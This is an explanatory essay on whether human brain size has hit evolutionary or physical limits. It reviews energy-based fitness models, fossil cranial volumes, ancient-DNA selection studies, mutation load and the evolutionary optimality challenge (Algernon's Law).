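lifetime offspring ∝ sum over all ages of (chance of being alive × amount of reproductive tissue)

Growing reproductive tissue early lets an individual have children sooner. Growing a larger brain delays them, but it can provide more food later, which supports more reproductive tissue.

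The model's inputs fall into three groups. Thirteen come from measurements, such as the energy needed to maintain brain tissue, which is about 313 megajoules per kilogram a year, ten times that of the rest of the body. Nine concern learning, memory, a mother's help and similar matters. Few data were available for these, so González-Forero and Gardner chose reasonable values that made the model's growth curves match those of real people. The last four are the shares of different challenges that a person faces in getting food.

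A challenge can be ecological (one person against nature), cooperative (two people against nature), competition between individuals, or competition between groups (one pair against another). González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixtures of the four to find the one that best reproduced an adult woman's brain and body weight. The best mixture was about 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It predicted a brain weight of 1.28 kilograms, against an observed 1.31.

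Ecological challenges alone produce a brain as large as a Neanderthal's, which is larger than ours, so these percentages do not measure how much each challenge added to our brain size. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller because a person can rely on a partner's skill and grow a smaller brain. Competition between individuals does not favor large brains because rivals become cleverer too, and food gets so hard to win that a large brain is no longer an advantage. In some runs, females stop growing their brains and bodies and reproduce early.

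The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the modellers adjusted three free shares (the fourth is fixed, since they must add up to 100 per cent) to fit only two numbers, brain weight and body weight. They had also tuned the nine uncertain inputs to human growth on the assumption that all challenges were ecological, which may have favoured an ecological answer. But the model cannot fit every species. No mixture gave a good match for *Homo floresiensis* or *Homo naledi*, two small-brained relatives of ours, or for the much older *Australopithecus afarensis*.

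Comparisons between living primates only partly agree with the ecological result. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicts the size of the whole brain better than population density does. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) also found consistent links between brain size and ecology, especially diet, but some evidence for a link with social life as well. These are correlations between species, so they cannot show that foraging made brains grow.

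### Skill that never stops growing

González-Forero and Gardner measure skill in terabytes of memory. Half of the brain's energy goes to skill, and remembering one terabyte uses 50 megajoules a year. A kilogram of brain can therefore maintain about

0.5 × 313 / 50 ≈ 3.1 terabytes

In this calculation, a human-sized brain holds about 4 terabytes, and a brain twice as heavy would hold twice as much. It does not include the longer wires, slower signals and lack of space that concerned Hofman and Cochrane.

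Food does not rise in proportion to skill. For ecological challenges, the chance of success without a mother's help is

exp(0.6 × S) / (exp(0.6 × S) + 1.15)

where S is skill in terabytes. It is 47 per cent with no skill, 91 per cent with 4 terabytes and 99 per cent with 8. Doubling a human-sized brain would therefore raise a person's energy intake by about 9 per cent, but the added tissue would use roughly another fifth of her present energy budget. The benefit levels off because nobody can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, not because a larger brain works less well.

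The result depends largely on the shape of this curve. González-Forero and Gardner also tried a curve on which the returns to skill diminish faster. The table gives the adult brain sizes they predicted for ecological challenges alone, at three levels of upkeep.

| Upkeep of brain tissue, per kilogram a year | Brain size if returns to skill fall off slowly | Brain size if returns fall off quickly |
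|---|---|---|
| 310 MJ | 1.54 kg | 1.03 kg |
| 340 MJ | 1.40 kg | 0.91 kg |
| 370 MJ | 1.28 kg | not given |

With the same upkeep, one curve leads to a brain 50% larger than the other. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only with the slower curve. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might produce such a curve, because young people who can learn from everyone else keep gaining useful skills for longer. But the model does not include culture, and McElreath calls any connection speculative. He also notes that some predictions depend heavily on exactly how skill turns into reproductive success, and that there are few measurements of how skill grows with age.

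The middle column also shows that brain size multiplied by upkeep is about 475 megajoules a year in all three rows. When brain tissue needs more energy to run, the model's females grow less of it, and their brains use the same total energy. Because the model ties skill to that energy and not to weight, their skill stays at about 4.7 or 4.8 terabytes even when the brain shrinks by a sixth. This result follows from the model's assumption about energy and skill. Real brain tissue that used more energy would not necessarily store more.

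The model addresses the fitness optimum but cannot locate a design limit, because it assumes that skill keeps rising with brain size. As with the two invented species, a rival model in which skill levels off could probably predict the same 1.3 kilograms, given suitable inputs.

### Brains that grow as a by-product

The 2018 model describes only the endpoint of evolution. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero later followed the same model generation by generation to find what selection was acting on. He started from ancestors with australopithecine-sized brains and bodies, then changed the mixture of challenges and made the returns to skill fall more slowly. Brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, although selection never acted directly on brain size.

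A trait is under direct selection if changing that trait alone would change the number of offspring. In this model every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility depends only on her number of mature ovarian follicles, the sacs that release eggs. A larger brain does not give a female more children if her number of follicles stays the same, so direct selection favours only more follicles.

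In González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model, larger brains evolve because development links brain size to the number of ovarian follicles. A female who puts more energy into her brain when young has fewer follicles early on. If food is hard to get and learning continues to bring benefits, her skills get her more energy later, and she has more follicles as an adult. Under these conditions, mutations that enlarge the brain also raise later fertility, so selection for fertility spreads them. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a "spandrel", the biologists' term for a by-product of selection for something else.

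*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) acknowledges that the absence of direct selection follows from a definition of fitness in which brains affect neither survival nor fertility directly. If clever females escaped more predators in the model, there would be direct selection for brains. Even without that effect, cleverness matters a great deal because it brings in food. The fitness optimum counts every effect of a larger brain on offspring, including effects through food, so brain size could still have an optimum without direct selection for it.

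By the end of the simulated expansion, the brain is slightly larger than the size that would maximize fitness if brain size could change on its own. A smaller brain doesn't evolve because genes in the model control how much energy goes to each tissue at each age, rather than brain size directly. A mutation that shrinks the brain therefore also alters the body and the follicles. Evolution stops when no change to the energy schedule would raise fitness, even if a smaller brain considered alone would.

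The brain size a simulation reaches also depends on its starting point. With the same challenges and the same returns to skill, ancestors with large enough bodies evolved human-sized brains, but the brain disappeared in a run with a different starting schedule. When all challenges were ecological, brains grew from either starting point. If a species' brain size depends on its starting point in this way, even a complete description of its present environment would not be enough to predict where brain size stops.

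Both results warrant caution. The simulated females reproduce by cloning, and mutations are rare and tiny, so evolution can't jump to a much different schedule, even a better one. González-Forero concludes that the model shows why human brain size could have evolved, not why it did. The 2025 paper also reports mismatches with fossils, such as simulated Neanderthals that reach their full brain size too early.

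González-Forero and Gómez-Robles support the by-product account with a growing body of genetic evidence, including a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and in the testis. The evidence fits a link between brains and fertility, but it supports this model only weakly. In the model, the two are linked because a skilled female gets more food, which would happen even if no genes were active in both brains and ovaries.

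Their main proposal is to test many rival models in the same way. One run of the original model took three to four days, and the new method takes about four minutes, so they think systematic comparison has become practical. They want to compare the models with data on how children of each species grew as well as adult sizes, because two models that predict the same adult brain may predict different childhoods. Growth data might also help show whether a brain stopped growing because extra skill no longer brought in enough food or because extra tissue no longer added enough skill. So far they have compared only one model with the data, and they did so by eye.

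## Skulls, genomes and family size: whether human brain growth stopped

The evolutionary and physical claims about the limits of the human brain both assume that our brains stopped growing. Anthropologists can check this because a skull grows to fit its brain. They measure the volume of the braincase, or cranial capacity, and each millilitre holds roughly a gram of brain. Geneticists can also read DNA from bones up to 18,000 years old, and for the last century they can compare people's DNA with the number of children they had.

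### Seven million years of skulls

The earliest *hominins*, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees, had brains of about 350 millilitres. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average for our species peaked at 1,499 millilitres late in the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age. The table adds volumes from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* and a modern average from *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*.

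| Group | When it lived | Cranial capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | About 7 million years ago | About 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | About 3 million years ago | About 450 ml |
| *Homo naledi* | At the same time as Neanderthals | 465 to 610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | About 430 ml |
| Neanderthals | Until about 40,000 years ago | About 1,350 to 1,500 ml |
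| *Homo sapiens*, late Palaeolithic | Before about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml on average |
| *Homo sapiens* | Today | About 1,350 ml on average |

Neanderthals died out with brains as large as ours. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, made sophisticated tools with a brain the size of an ape's. Brains have also shrunk in other primates. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) used data from 37 living and 23 extinct species to estimate the brain sizes of their ancestors. Brains generally grew, but they shrank along several branches, both in absolute terms and relative to the body.

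In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined fourteen studies of the human lineage and found that brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The second pause lasted about 800,000 years, longer than our species has existed, and brains grew again afterwards, so a long pause doesn't prove that a lineage has reached its limit.

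*Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* dates sudden increases in brain size to about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago, on top of a gradual rise. The first, an 80 per cent expansion, came with *Homo erectus*, when temporary lakes covered more of the East African Rift Valley than at any other time. If the lakes contributed to the expansion, which a coincidence in time can't prove, the brain size that natural selection favoured depended on the climate.

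### Growth within a species

Brains could have grown within each species, or only when a larger-brained species replaced a smaller-brained one. If species normally keep the brain size they start with, a halt in our brain growth needs no special explanation. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* leans toward the replacement view, because the fossil record contains so many periods without growth that steady pressure toward larger brains within species looks unlikely.

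Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They gathered 285 cranial capacities dating from about 7 million years ago to the end of the Pleistocene, about 11,700 years ago. They split each skull's date into the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. If brains grew only through one species replacing another, late members of a species would have brains no larger than early members. But a skull's date relative to its species' average predicted its volume, whereas the species' average date did not. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, species labels and family trees.

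The growth was also steeper in later species, including our own, and steepest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also favours a model in which growth accelerated, but by only about 1.5 points over the next best model, on a scale where statisticians usually want a lead of at least 2.

One weakness in Püschel's method is how it fills in missing body masses. Only 101 of the 285 skulls had an estimate of body mass, so the researchers gave each of the others a random value from the range for its species. Because random values don't track individual brain size, the method was likely to find no link between brain and body size within a species, and it found none. The main finding probably holds, because living people and other primates also show only a weak link, and a different way of filling the gaps gave the same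 results.

The date when human brain growth stopped remains uncertain. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* puts brain size within the present-day range by 300,000 years ago. But the average could still have been below today's, and both Püschel and Gingerich find that growth continued long afterwards.

### Did brains shrink?

Some anthropologists think human brains have shrunk since the Palaeolithic. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decline at about 10 per cent over the last 10,000 years. That is 100 to 150 millilitres, or about one standard deviation (the typical distance between an individual and the average), and it matches the drop from 1,499 to 1,350 in the table. According to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, brains shrank around the world after farming began, and by more than smaller bodies would explain.

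In *When and why did human brains decrease in size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) tried to date the decline in human brain size. They ran a change-point analysis on 985 fossil and modern skulls, which fits a line to the data and lets it bend at the dates that most improve the fit. The line bent upwards about 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, and downwards only about 3,000 years ago. They compared people with ants, and proposed that members of large societies could rely on knowledge held by the group and so needed smaller brains.

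Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed part of the same data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* They objected that more than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, leaving few from the millennia around the supposed drop. They found no reduction over the last 30,000 years and thought brain size had probably been stable for 300,000 years. DeSilva's group replied in 2023 that several independent lines of evidence show a decline, and that only its timing and cause are in doubt.

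Small samples make this hard to settle. If individuals typically differ from the average by 125 millilitres, the average of ten skulls is uncertain by about 40. A drop of 150 millilitres would usually show up in such a sample, but a drop of 30 would not. Finding no drop is therefore much stronger evidence against a large drop than against a small one. The mix of men and women also affects the result, because men's skulls are larger on average.

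The growth model of González-Forero and Gómez-Robles produces a decrease of only about 20 grams, starting some 180,000 years ago, so it gives little support to the idea of a large, recent drop. Neither side of the dispute thinks brains are larger now than they were 30,000 years ago. Gingerich thinks growth ended about 10,000 years ago, while Villmoare and Grabowski think it ended 300,000 years ago. Either way, the present halt is much shorter than the earlier pause of 800,000 years.

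### Selection in ancient DNA

Skulls show how large brains were, but selection could have been changing brains in other ways. DNA gives more direct evidence of selection, because selection changes how common genetic variants are. For a trait that many variants affect, geneticists first run a *genome-wide association study*, which checks variants across the genome in living people for links with the trait. They then add up the variants each person carries, weighted by the strength of each link, to get a *polygenic score*, which loosely predicts the trait.

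Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, a study from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, analysed 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. For each variant they fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + s × t + ancestry

where p is how common the variant is, a is a constant, t is time in steps of two generations (58 years) and s is the strength of selection. The ancestry term absorbs the differences that follow from how closely the individuals are related. Among the variants with clear signs of selection, the median strength was 0.0086. At that strength, a variant that 10 per cent of chromosomes carried 10,000 years ago would be on about 33 per cent today.

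The ancestry term is essential because migration can change a region's average scores without any selection, as newcomers mix with or replace the earlier inhabitants. The trend in the height score, for example, was highly significant before the correction for ancestry and not significant after it.

With the correction, the genetic variants that today go with higher intelligence test scores became more common overall, raising their combined score by 0.74 standard deviations, give or take 0.12, over ten millennia. The scores for years of schooling and household income rose by 0.63 and 1.12 standard deviations. Most of the change came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with Reich, the podcaster Dwarkesh rounds the cognitive change up to a full standard deviation.

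Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume. If selection favoured better thinking in this period, it seems to have done so without enlarging the brain, much as the fruit flies bred for learning improved without selection for brain size. Nobody knows which trait selection favoured. Schools and intelligence tests did not exist for most of those ten millennia, and the researchers could not separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest. The variants that raise these scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have raised the scores as a side effect.

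They checked the schooling result in two ways. Using effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry follows different patterns from that of ancient Europeans, they found the same direction of change. They also used family studies, which separate a variant's effect on its carrier from the effect of the home the parents provide. All three of their tests still pointed upwards, but only weakly. If there had been no selection, the chance of a result that strong would have been between 1.5 and 3 per cent in each test.

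*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that a genetic score for general cognition rose over time in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. Its data came from a public collection of ancient DNA that probably overlaps with Akbari's, so it is not a fully independent check. In the same people, a score built only from certain fast-evolving DNA regions linked to language did not change. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* notes that association studies of intelligence measure performance shaped by Western schooling.

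Other researchers disagree about how much selection there was. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks welcomes Akbari's result as confirmation of a model of accelerating evolution that he helped propose almost twenty years earlier. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 24 clear signals in Europe, where Akbari's group counts 479. They attribute most of the gap between European scans to how strict a threshold each group sets, and say that their own test would miss about half of the variants with a selection strength of 0.02.

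Their findings on whole traits differ more seriously. Akbari and colleagues report that selection pushed down the scores for waist-to-hip ratio and type 2 diabetes. Colbran and colleagues find *stabilising* selection on both, which held the scores near one value. They warn that association studies can mistake ancestry for an effect of genes, so their main test applied European results only to people from elsewhere. When they also ran the test in Europe, they found the same pattern for waist-to-hip ratio. The difference in regions therefore cannot explain the conflict over that trait, though the difference in methods might. The rise in the cognitive scores is a serious finding, but its meaning will remain uncertain until someone resolves this conflict.

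None of this evidence compares the abilities of different populations. Akbari's result is a trend over time in one part of the world. According to *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, researchers have confirmed strong effects of selection on population differences mainly for diet, disease resistance and skin colour. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes*, an essay on the misuse of Akbari's paper to rank groups of people, argues that family studies and corrections for ancestry are direct evidence against such rankings.

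### More schooling, fewer children

The direction reversed in the twentieth century. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) compared genetic scores for schooling with the family histories of more than 100,000 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. The link was stronger in women, and it remained after the researchers accounted for each person's actual schooling. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

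*Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) found the same pattern in Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Beauchamp estimated that selection was lowering schooling by about a month and a half per generation, but schooling rose by years over the same era because of social rather than genetic changes. He cautioned against projecting the estimate beyond a single generation.

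Schooling is an imperfect measure of intelligence. It also depends on money, health, ambition, family expectations and the law, so a variant can be linked to schooling without affecting intelligence. The score predicts an individual's schooling poorly, and even its link with schooling may be partly misleading. If a region has both good schools and, by chance, a higher frequency of some variant, the variant will appear to promote schooling. Parents who carry certain variants may also provide a more studious home, which helps their children whether or not they inherit the variants. In *Luck, Lottery, or Legacy?*, part of an exchange with the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden, Coop and Przeworski (2022) argue that she misinterprets such studies and overstates what can be learned from them about social inequality.

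The Icelandic decline is small in any one generation but fast for evolution. The ancient score rose 0.63 standard deviations over 10,000 years, an average of about 0.0006 per decade, and Iceland's score fell about 16 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scores and most of the ancient rise came in one part of the period.

Natural selection can also act quickly on aspects of family life unrelated to schooling. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a study of a historical Canadian population in which women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years. The researchers attributed the change to natural selection.

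### An optimum that moves

Akbari and colleagues also describe a variant of the gene *TYK2* that makes people with two copies very prone to tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. The researchers suggest that this happened because different diseases became common at different times. The variant presumably worked the same way in the body throughout, but its effect on survival changed.

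The genetic variants linked to schooling may have followed a similar course. Something associated with them helped people leave descendants in the Bronze Age, but in modern Iceland something associated with them delays parenthood. Long education and reliable contraception could produce this reversal without any change in how neurons work. If some of these variants do improve thinking, the level of ability at which people have the most children has fallen, and selection has been moving people away from a level their brains can reach.

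Such a reversal is relevant to the fitness optimum, which depends on surroundings that can change within a lifetime. It is not evidence about a physical limit, because Icelanders with higher scores would have had fewer children whether the best possible brain was slightly better than ours or a thousand times better.

### Why growth may have stopped

The brain's energy use, which the earlier models include, could explain the halt, and so could limits imposed by childbirth. The traditional view, often called the obstetrical dilemma, is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis while a large-brained baby needs a wide one, so the birth canal limits the size of the newborn's head. Human newborns have brains of about 400 millilitres, compared with 145 in chimpanzees.

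However, a human brain grows from 400 millilitres at birth to about 1,350 in adulthood. An adult brain 10 per cent larger would need about 14 per cent more growth after birth, but no larger head at birth. Late Palaeolithic people had brains of that size on average, though their bodies were also larger. So birth may limit the size of a newborn's brain without determining the size of an adult's.

Later researchers also questioned the claim about walking. Warrener and colleagues (2015), in *A wider pelvis does not increase locomotor cost in humans*, measured the oxygen that men and women used while walking and running, and found that wider hips did not increase the energy needed for either. Dunsworth and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, proposed that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. If they are right, difficult birth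 is mostly another consequence of the energy a fetus needs. A narrow pelvis might still have other advantages, such as supporting the organs above it, so these findings weaken the older view but don't rule it out.

Harmful mutations could also hold a population back. Selection removes them, but new ones keep arising, and the two processes balance when

frequency ≈ mutation rate / loss of offspring per copy

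If a gene breaks in 1 of every 100,000 copies per generation, and carriers of a broken copy have 1 per cent fewer offspring, broken copies will settle at a frequency of about 1 in 1,000. With thousands of genes active in the brain, almost everybody would carry a few broken copies. A more elaborate brain that needed more genes would have more that could break, and the harm from broken copies might eventually cancel its advantage.

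The measured effect of the rarest mutations is modest. *What can rare variant genetics tell us about cognition and intellectual difficulties?* describes a study by Ganna and colleagues of 14,133 people from Sweden, Estonia and Finland, about a third of whom had schizophrenia. About a quarter of the participants had a very rare mutation that disrupted a gene evolution has kept nearly unchanged, and about a quarter had one that probably damaged such a gene. Each such mutation was associated with about three months less schooling, and more than twice that if the gene was especially active in the brain.

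At half a mutation per person, this class lowers average schooling by about a month and a half. More common mutations with weaker effects might lower it much more. But a mutation load of any size means that the typical person falls short of what the same brain plan could achieve with fewer mutations. It would keep people below both the fitness optimum and any physical limit.

Finally, lack of time seems unlikely to have limited brain size, because brains can evolve quickly. Gingerich puts the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as in field studies of living animals. If a standard deviation is about 10 per cent of brain size, tripling the brain takes between 11 and 12 standard deviations. If every change were an increase of 0.15, that would take fewer than 80 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. The actual growth took about 3 million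 years, so most of the changes must have cancelled each other out.

Brain size could not keep increasing at that pace, because much of the change between generations comes from diet and chance, and steady selection eventually uses up the variants it acts on. But even at a hundredth of that rate, it would triple in about 220,000 years. Lack of time is a better explanation for the absence of improvements that require rare new mutations, or several mutations that help only in combination. Skulls and ancient DNA can't show how many such improvements never arose, because they record only variants that did.

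## What an evolutionary stopping point says about what is possible

Skulls and ancient DNA do not conclusively show when or why human brain growth stopped, but many arguments for a ceiling on intelligence start from the fact that it did. They move from there to a limit on all thinking systems through a series of claims, each of which needs an additional premise.

| Step | Claim | Extra premise it needs |
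|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human brains stopped growing | None beyond the evidence from skulls |
| 2 | Larger brains did not pay in offspring | Selection caused the halt, and not harmful mutations or a lack of suitable variants |
| 3 | Larger brains would not be more capable | Any more capable brain would also have led to more offspring |
| 4 | No brain made of nerve cells could be more capable | No other arrangement of nerve cells works better than the primate one |
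| 5 | Nothing could be more capable | No other material works better than nerve cells |

From step 2 onwards, each claim is about a different limit: the fitness optimum, the design limit, the neuron limit and the physical limit, in that order.

### Testing the chain

The halt in brain growth is fairly good evidence that larger brains gave no overall reproductive advantage. Brain size can evolve quickly, so if people with larger brains had kept raising more children, the average should have kept rising. The evidence is weaker if further growth needed rare new mutations. It also applies only to the period of the halt, since brains grew again after the earlier pause of 800,000 years.

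Larger brains might have been more capable without increasing reproductive success. The large-brained guppies, for example, learned some tasks better but had fewer young.

Data on people also count against the claim that ability has peaked at our present brain size, because people with larger brains tend to do better than others, which would not happen if ability peaked at the average size. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If a typical person's brain differs from the average by 125 millilitres, people with that much extra would score about 6 IQ points above average. A common cause such as good childhood nutrition might explain part of the link, so it does not prove that added tissue would make anyone smarter.

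Primate brains may still have a maximum useful size, larger than ours. Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that only the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed at which they work correlate tightly with intelligence across species. Growth adds neurons but slows signals. Hofman and Cochrane tried to calculate the size at which the delays outweigh the added neurons, and their answers were two to three times our brain volume. The support for a design limit comes from such calculations, not from the date at which brains stopped growing.

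Generalizing from primate brains to all brains made of nerve cells depends on evolution having found the best arrangement. The main evidence for this is that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have similar circuits. But Fox also describes how the embryo's brain wires itself through a long sequence of signals and nudges between cells, which evolution has entrenched. If the early steps are hard to change, these animals could share circuits because they inherited them, whether or not better ones are possible.

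Some animals do more with less brain tissue. Fox notes that a honeybee, whose brain weighs about a milligram, finds its way through mazes and landscapes as well as mammals do. If a 1.4-kilogram brain could pack neurons as densely as a parrot's or songbird's, it would hold about 170 billion of them, compared with our 86 billion. Nobody knows whether a brain that size could do this, or whether it would think better, but the possibility means step 4 doesn't follow from step 3.

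### How popular accounts join the steps

Fox begins with evolution and soon moves to physics. He mentions the birth canal as a possible obstacle to larger brains, but assumes that evolution could solve this problem. He also considers whether evolution could add neurons or speed up their signals, and suggests that such changes would soon meet physical limits. He then extends the question to birds, porpoises and praying mantises, and wonders about "some physical limit to the evolution of neuron-based intelligence".

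That phrase can mean a limit on what nerve cells could do in any brain, or a limit on the brains that evolution can reach. Fox has evidence for both readings. The noise in thin axons is a limit on nerve cells themselves, while Heinrich Reichert's point is about evolution, which has to work with old parts. He compares the process to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. A shipyard with the right parts could build a better battleship, and Fox says that engineers could redesign computer chips from scratch when their transistors reach a limit.

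Near the end, Fox returns to the question of whether humans have reached the physical limits of brain complexity, "given the building blocks that are available to us". That qualification restricts the question to brains made of nerve cells, and even for those Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit. In his closing paragraphs, Fox turns to writing, computers and cooperation, and suggests that culture and computers may have "reduced the impetus for evolving greater individual smarts". This explanation relies on selection, not physics. If it is right, brains would have stopped improving even if they were far from any physical limit.

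According to the article's subtitle, physics may well prevent our brains from evolving into an "ever more powerful" thinking machine. Read literally, this rules out only endless improvement and is consistent with a brain ten times as capable as ours. The biochemist William Reville retold the article for readers of The Irish Times in 2011, in *Have we reached the limit of our intelligence?* He wrote that physical laws "will probably" prevent the brain from becoming a "significantly more powerful" thinking machine, which extends the claim from endless improvement to any large improvement. The summary above his column predicts "little evolutionary improvement" and doesn't mention physics.

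Reville keeps the diminishing returns to brain size, the noisy axons and the idea of pooling our intelligence. He leaves out Laughlin's doubt about a hard limit, Reichert's point about old parts and the suggestion that culture weakened selection, so a reader can't tell that brain evolution may have stopped for reasons other than physics. The column uses the word "evolving" throughout, so most of its claims are still about what natural selection will do. But the title is about whether we have reached the limit of our intelligence, and a reader who remembers only the title will think the column is about what is possible.

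### Why have we not evolved it already?

The strongest case for inferring limits from evolution comes from people who want to improve the human mind. Bostrom and Sandberg propose that anyone with an idea for enhancing the body or brain should first ask why, if the change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved it. They call this the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. Evolution has built systems far more complex than anything engineers have made, so anyone who claims to do better should be able to explain how.

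They define an enhancement as a change that makes some part of the body work better than in its normal healthy state, or adds a new ability. It may still be bad for its owner. Better sweat glands, for example, would count as an enhancement even if they left the person worse off. In the 2021 version, Bostrom and colleagues refer to a "beneficial" enhancement, which makes it clearer that the puzzle is about net gains. They add that repairing a working design should be easier than improving it, yet by some accounts medicine did more harm than good until about 1900.

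The best-known version for intelligence is an older one, from Yudkowsky (1996). *Algernon's Law*, named after a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, states that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Yudkowsky argues that our brains expanded recently and that many of their mechanisms are young, so these mechanisms have had little time to become too entangled to change easily. A simple mutation that greatly increased intelligence with no drawbacks should therefore have spread already. Since none has, any such mutation must have side effects that reduce the number of offspring.

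Yudkowsky calls the law a tool for people who want to improve the brain, and "not a physical law like the lightspeed limit". He thinks someone can get around it, but not by accident. In *The Algernon Argument* (2010), an essay listed in his *‘nootropic’ directory*, Gwern applied the same reasoning to nootropics, drugs and supplements that people take to think better. If a cheap pill made everyone much cleverer with no drawbacks, evolution could probably have made the body produce the same effect by itself.

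At least one genetic enhancement has had a hidden drawback. Researchers altered the genes of a strain of laboratory mice, nicknamed Doogie, to improve their memory. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the mice also became more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a handicap in the wild.

The strength of the argument depends on what "simple" means, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a population of 10,000 people, with 20,000 copies of each gene, lasts 300,000 years, or about 10,000 generations, and that breaking a certain gene would improve thinking enough for carriers to have 1 per cent more offspring. If the gene breaks in 1 of every 100,000 copies per generation, a new broken copy appears about every five generations, or 2,000 times in all. Chance eliminates most new variants while they are rare, but one with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of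 spreading. About 40 of the broken copies would therefore spread, so evolution would almost certainly have found the improvement.

The same gain might instead need a change to one particular letter of DNA, which happens in perhaps 1 of every 100 million copies per generation. The population would then produce the change about twice in 300,000 years, and the chance that it spread would be about 4 per cent. In today's population of billions, every such change turns up many times in each generation, but these new copies have not had time to become common.

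The Algernon argument is therefore strong against gains that a broken or weakened gene could produce. Many drugs work by blocking a protein, which has much the same effect as weakening its gene, so the argument also applies to them. The argument is weak against gains from a precise change to a gene, even a tiny one.

### Trade-offs that have changed

Bostrom and Sandberg give three kinds of good answer to their challenge. One is that the environment has changed, so a trait that once reduced the number of offspring no longer does. Their main example for the brain is food. At the earlier figure of 410 kilocalories a day, a brain one tenth larger would use about 40 more, or half a slice of bread. A family that often went hungry would notice the difference over the years of a childhood, as the feeding-hours model suggests, but most people in rich countries would not.

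Bostrom and Sandberg consider hypothetical treatments that would make the brain grow more in the womb, prolong its growth in infancy or raise the supply of mental energy. All of them meet the challenge, because we can see why they would have harmed our ancestors and why they need not harm us now. A child who matured more slowly would be much safer today than on the savannah.

The hungry mice in Padamsey's experiment come close to a working example, because saving energy on vision served no purpose in a laboratory where the next meal was guaranteed. However, leptin only restored their vision to its normal precision.

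The other familiar example is birth, where a larger head once endangered mother and child. Caesarean sections can now remove any limit set by the birth canal, though that limit may never have restricted adult brain size.

The demands on our brains have also changed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that hunter-gatherers had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while office workers need to concentrate on a text for hours. Drugs such as methylphenidate, which treats attention disorders, may help people concentrate but make them less aware of their surroundings. Bostrom and colleagues also think it might be worthwhile today to improve mathematical ability by using some of the cortex now devoted to smell or navigation.

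The case for stimulants that replace sleep is weaker. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and losing them may be as harmful as ever.

### Better for people, worse for reproduction

An improvement can also fail to evolve because people value something that selection does not favour. Contraception is the clearest example. Bostrom and colleagues discuss an imaginary pill that improves long-term memory. If neither a change in surroundings nor a limit on what evolution can produce explains why we lack the better memory, the pill presumably reduces the number of offspring somehow. If we can say how, and we would accept that effect, the pill meets the challenge. If nobody can say how, the unknown effect might be a serious illness that appears years later.

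Yudkowsky suspects that boredom and burnout belong in this category. People can pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, and he argues that selection may have limited our mental energy because the limit keeps us from pursuing such goals for long. If so, unlimited mental energy would benefit a scientist even though it would make her less likely to pass on her genes. He offers no test of this, and a brain that never tired might also have ordinary medical problems.

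*What is Algernon's Law?*, a short critique, dismisses the question because IQ correlates negatively with fertility. Icelandic data on schooling show a similar pattern. But this evidence comes from modern societies, and brains stopped growing long before those existed. It doesn't show that greater ability had already stopped leading to larger families by then.

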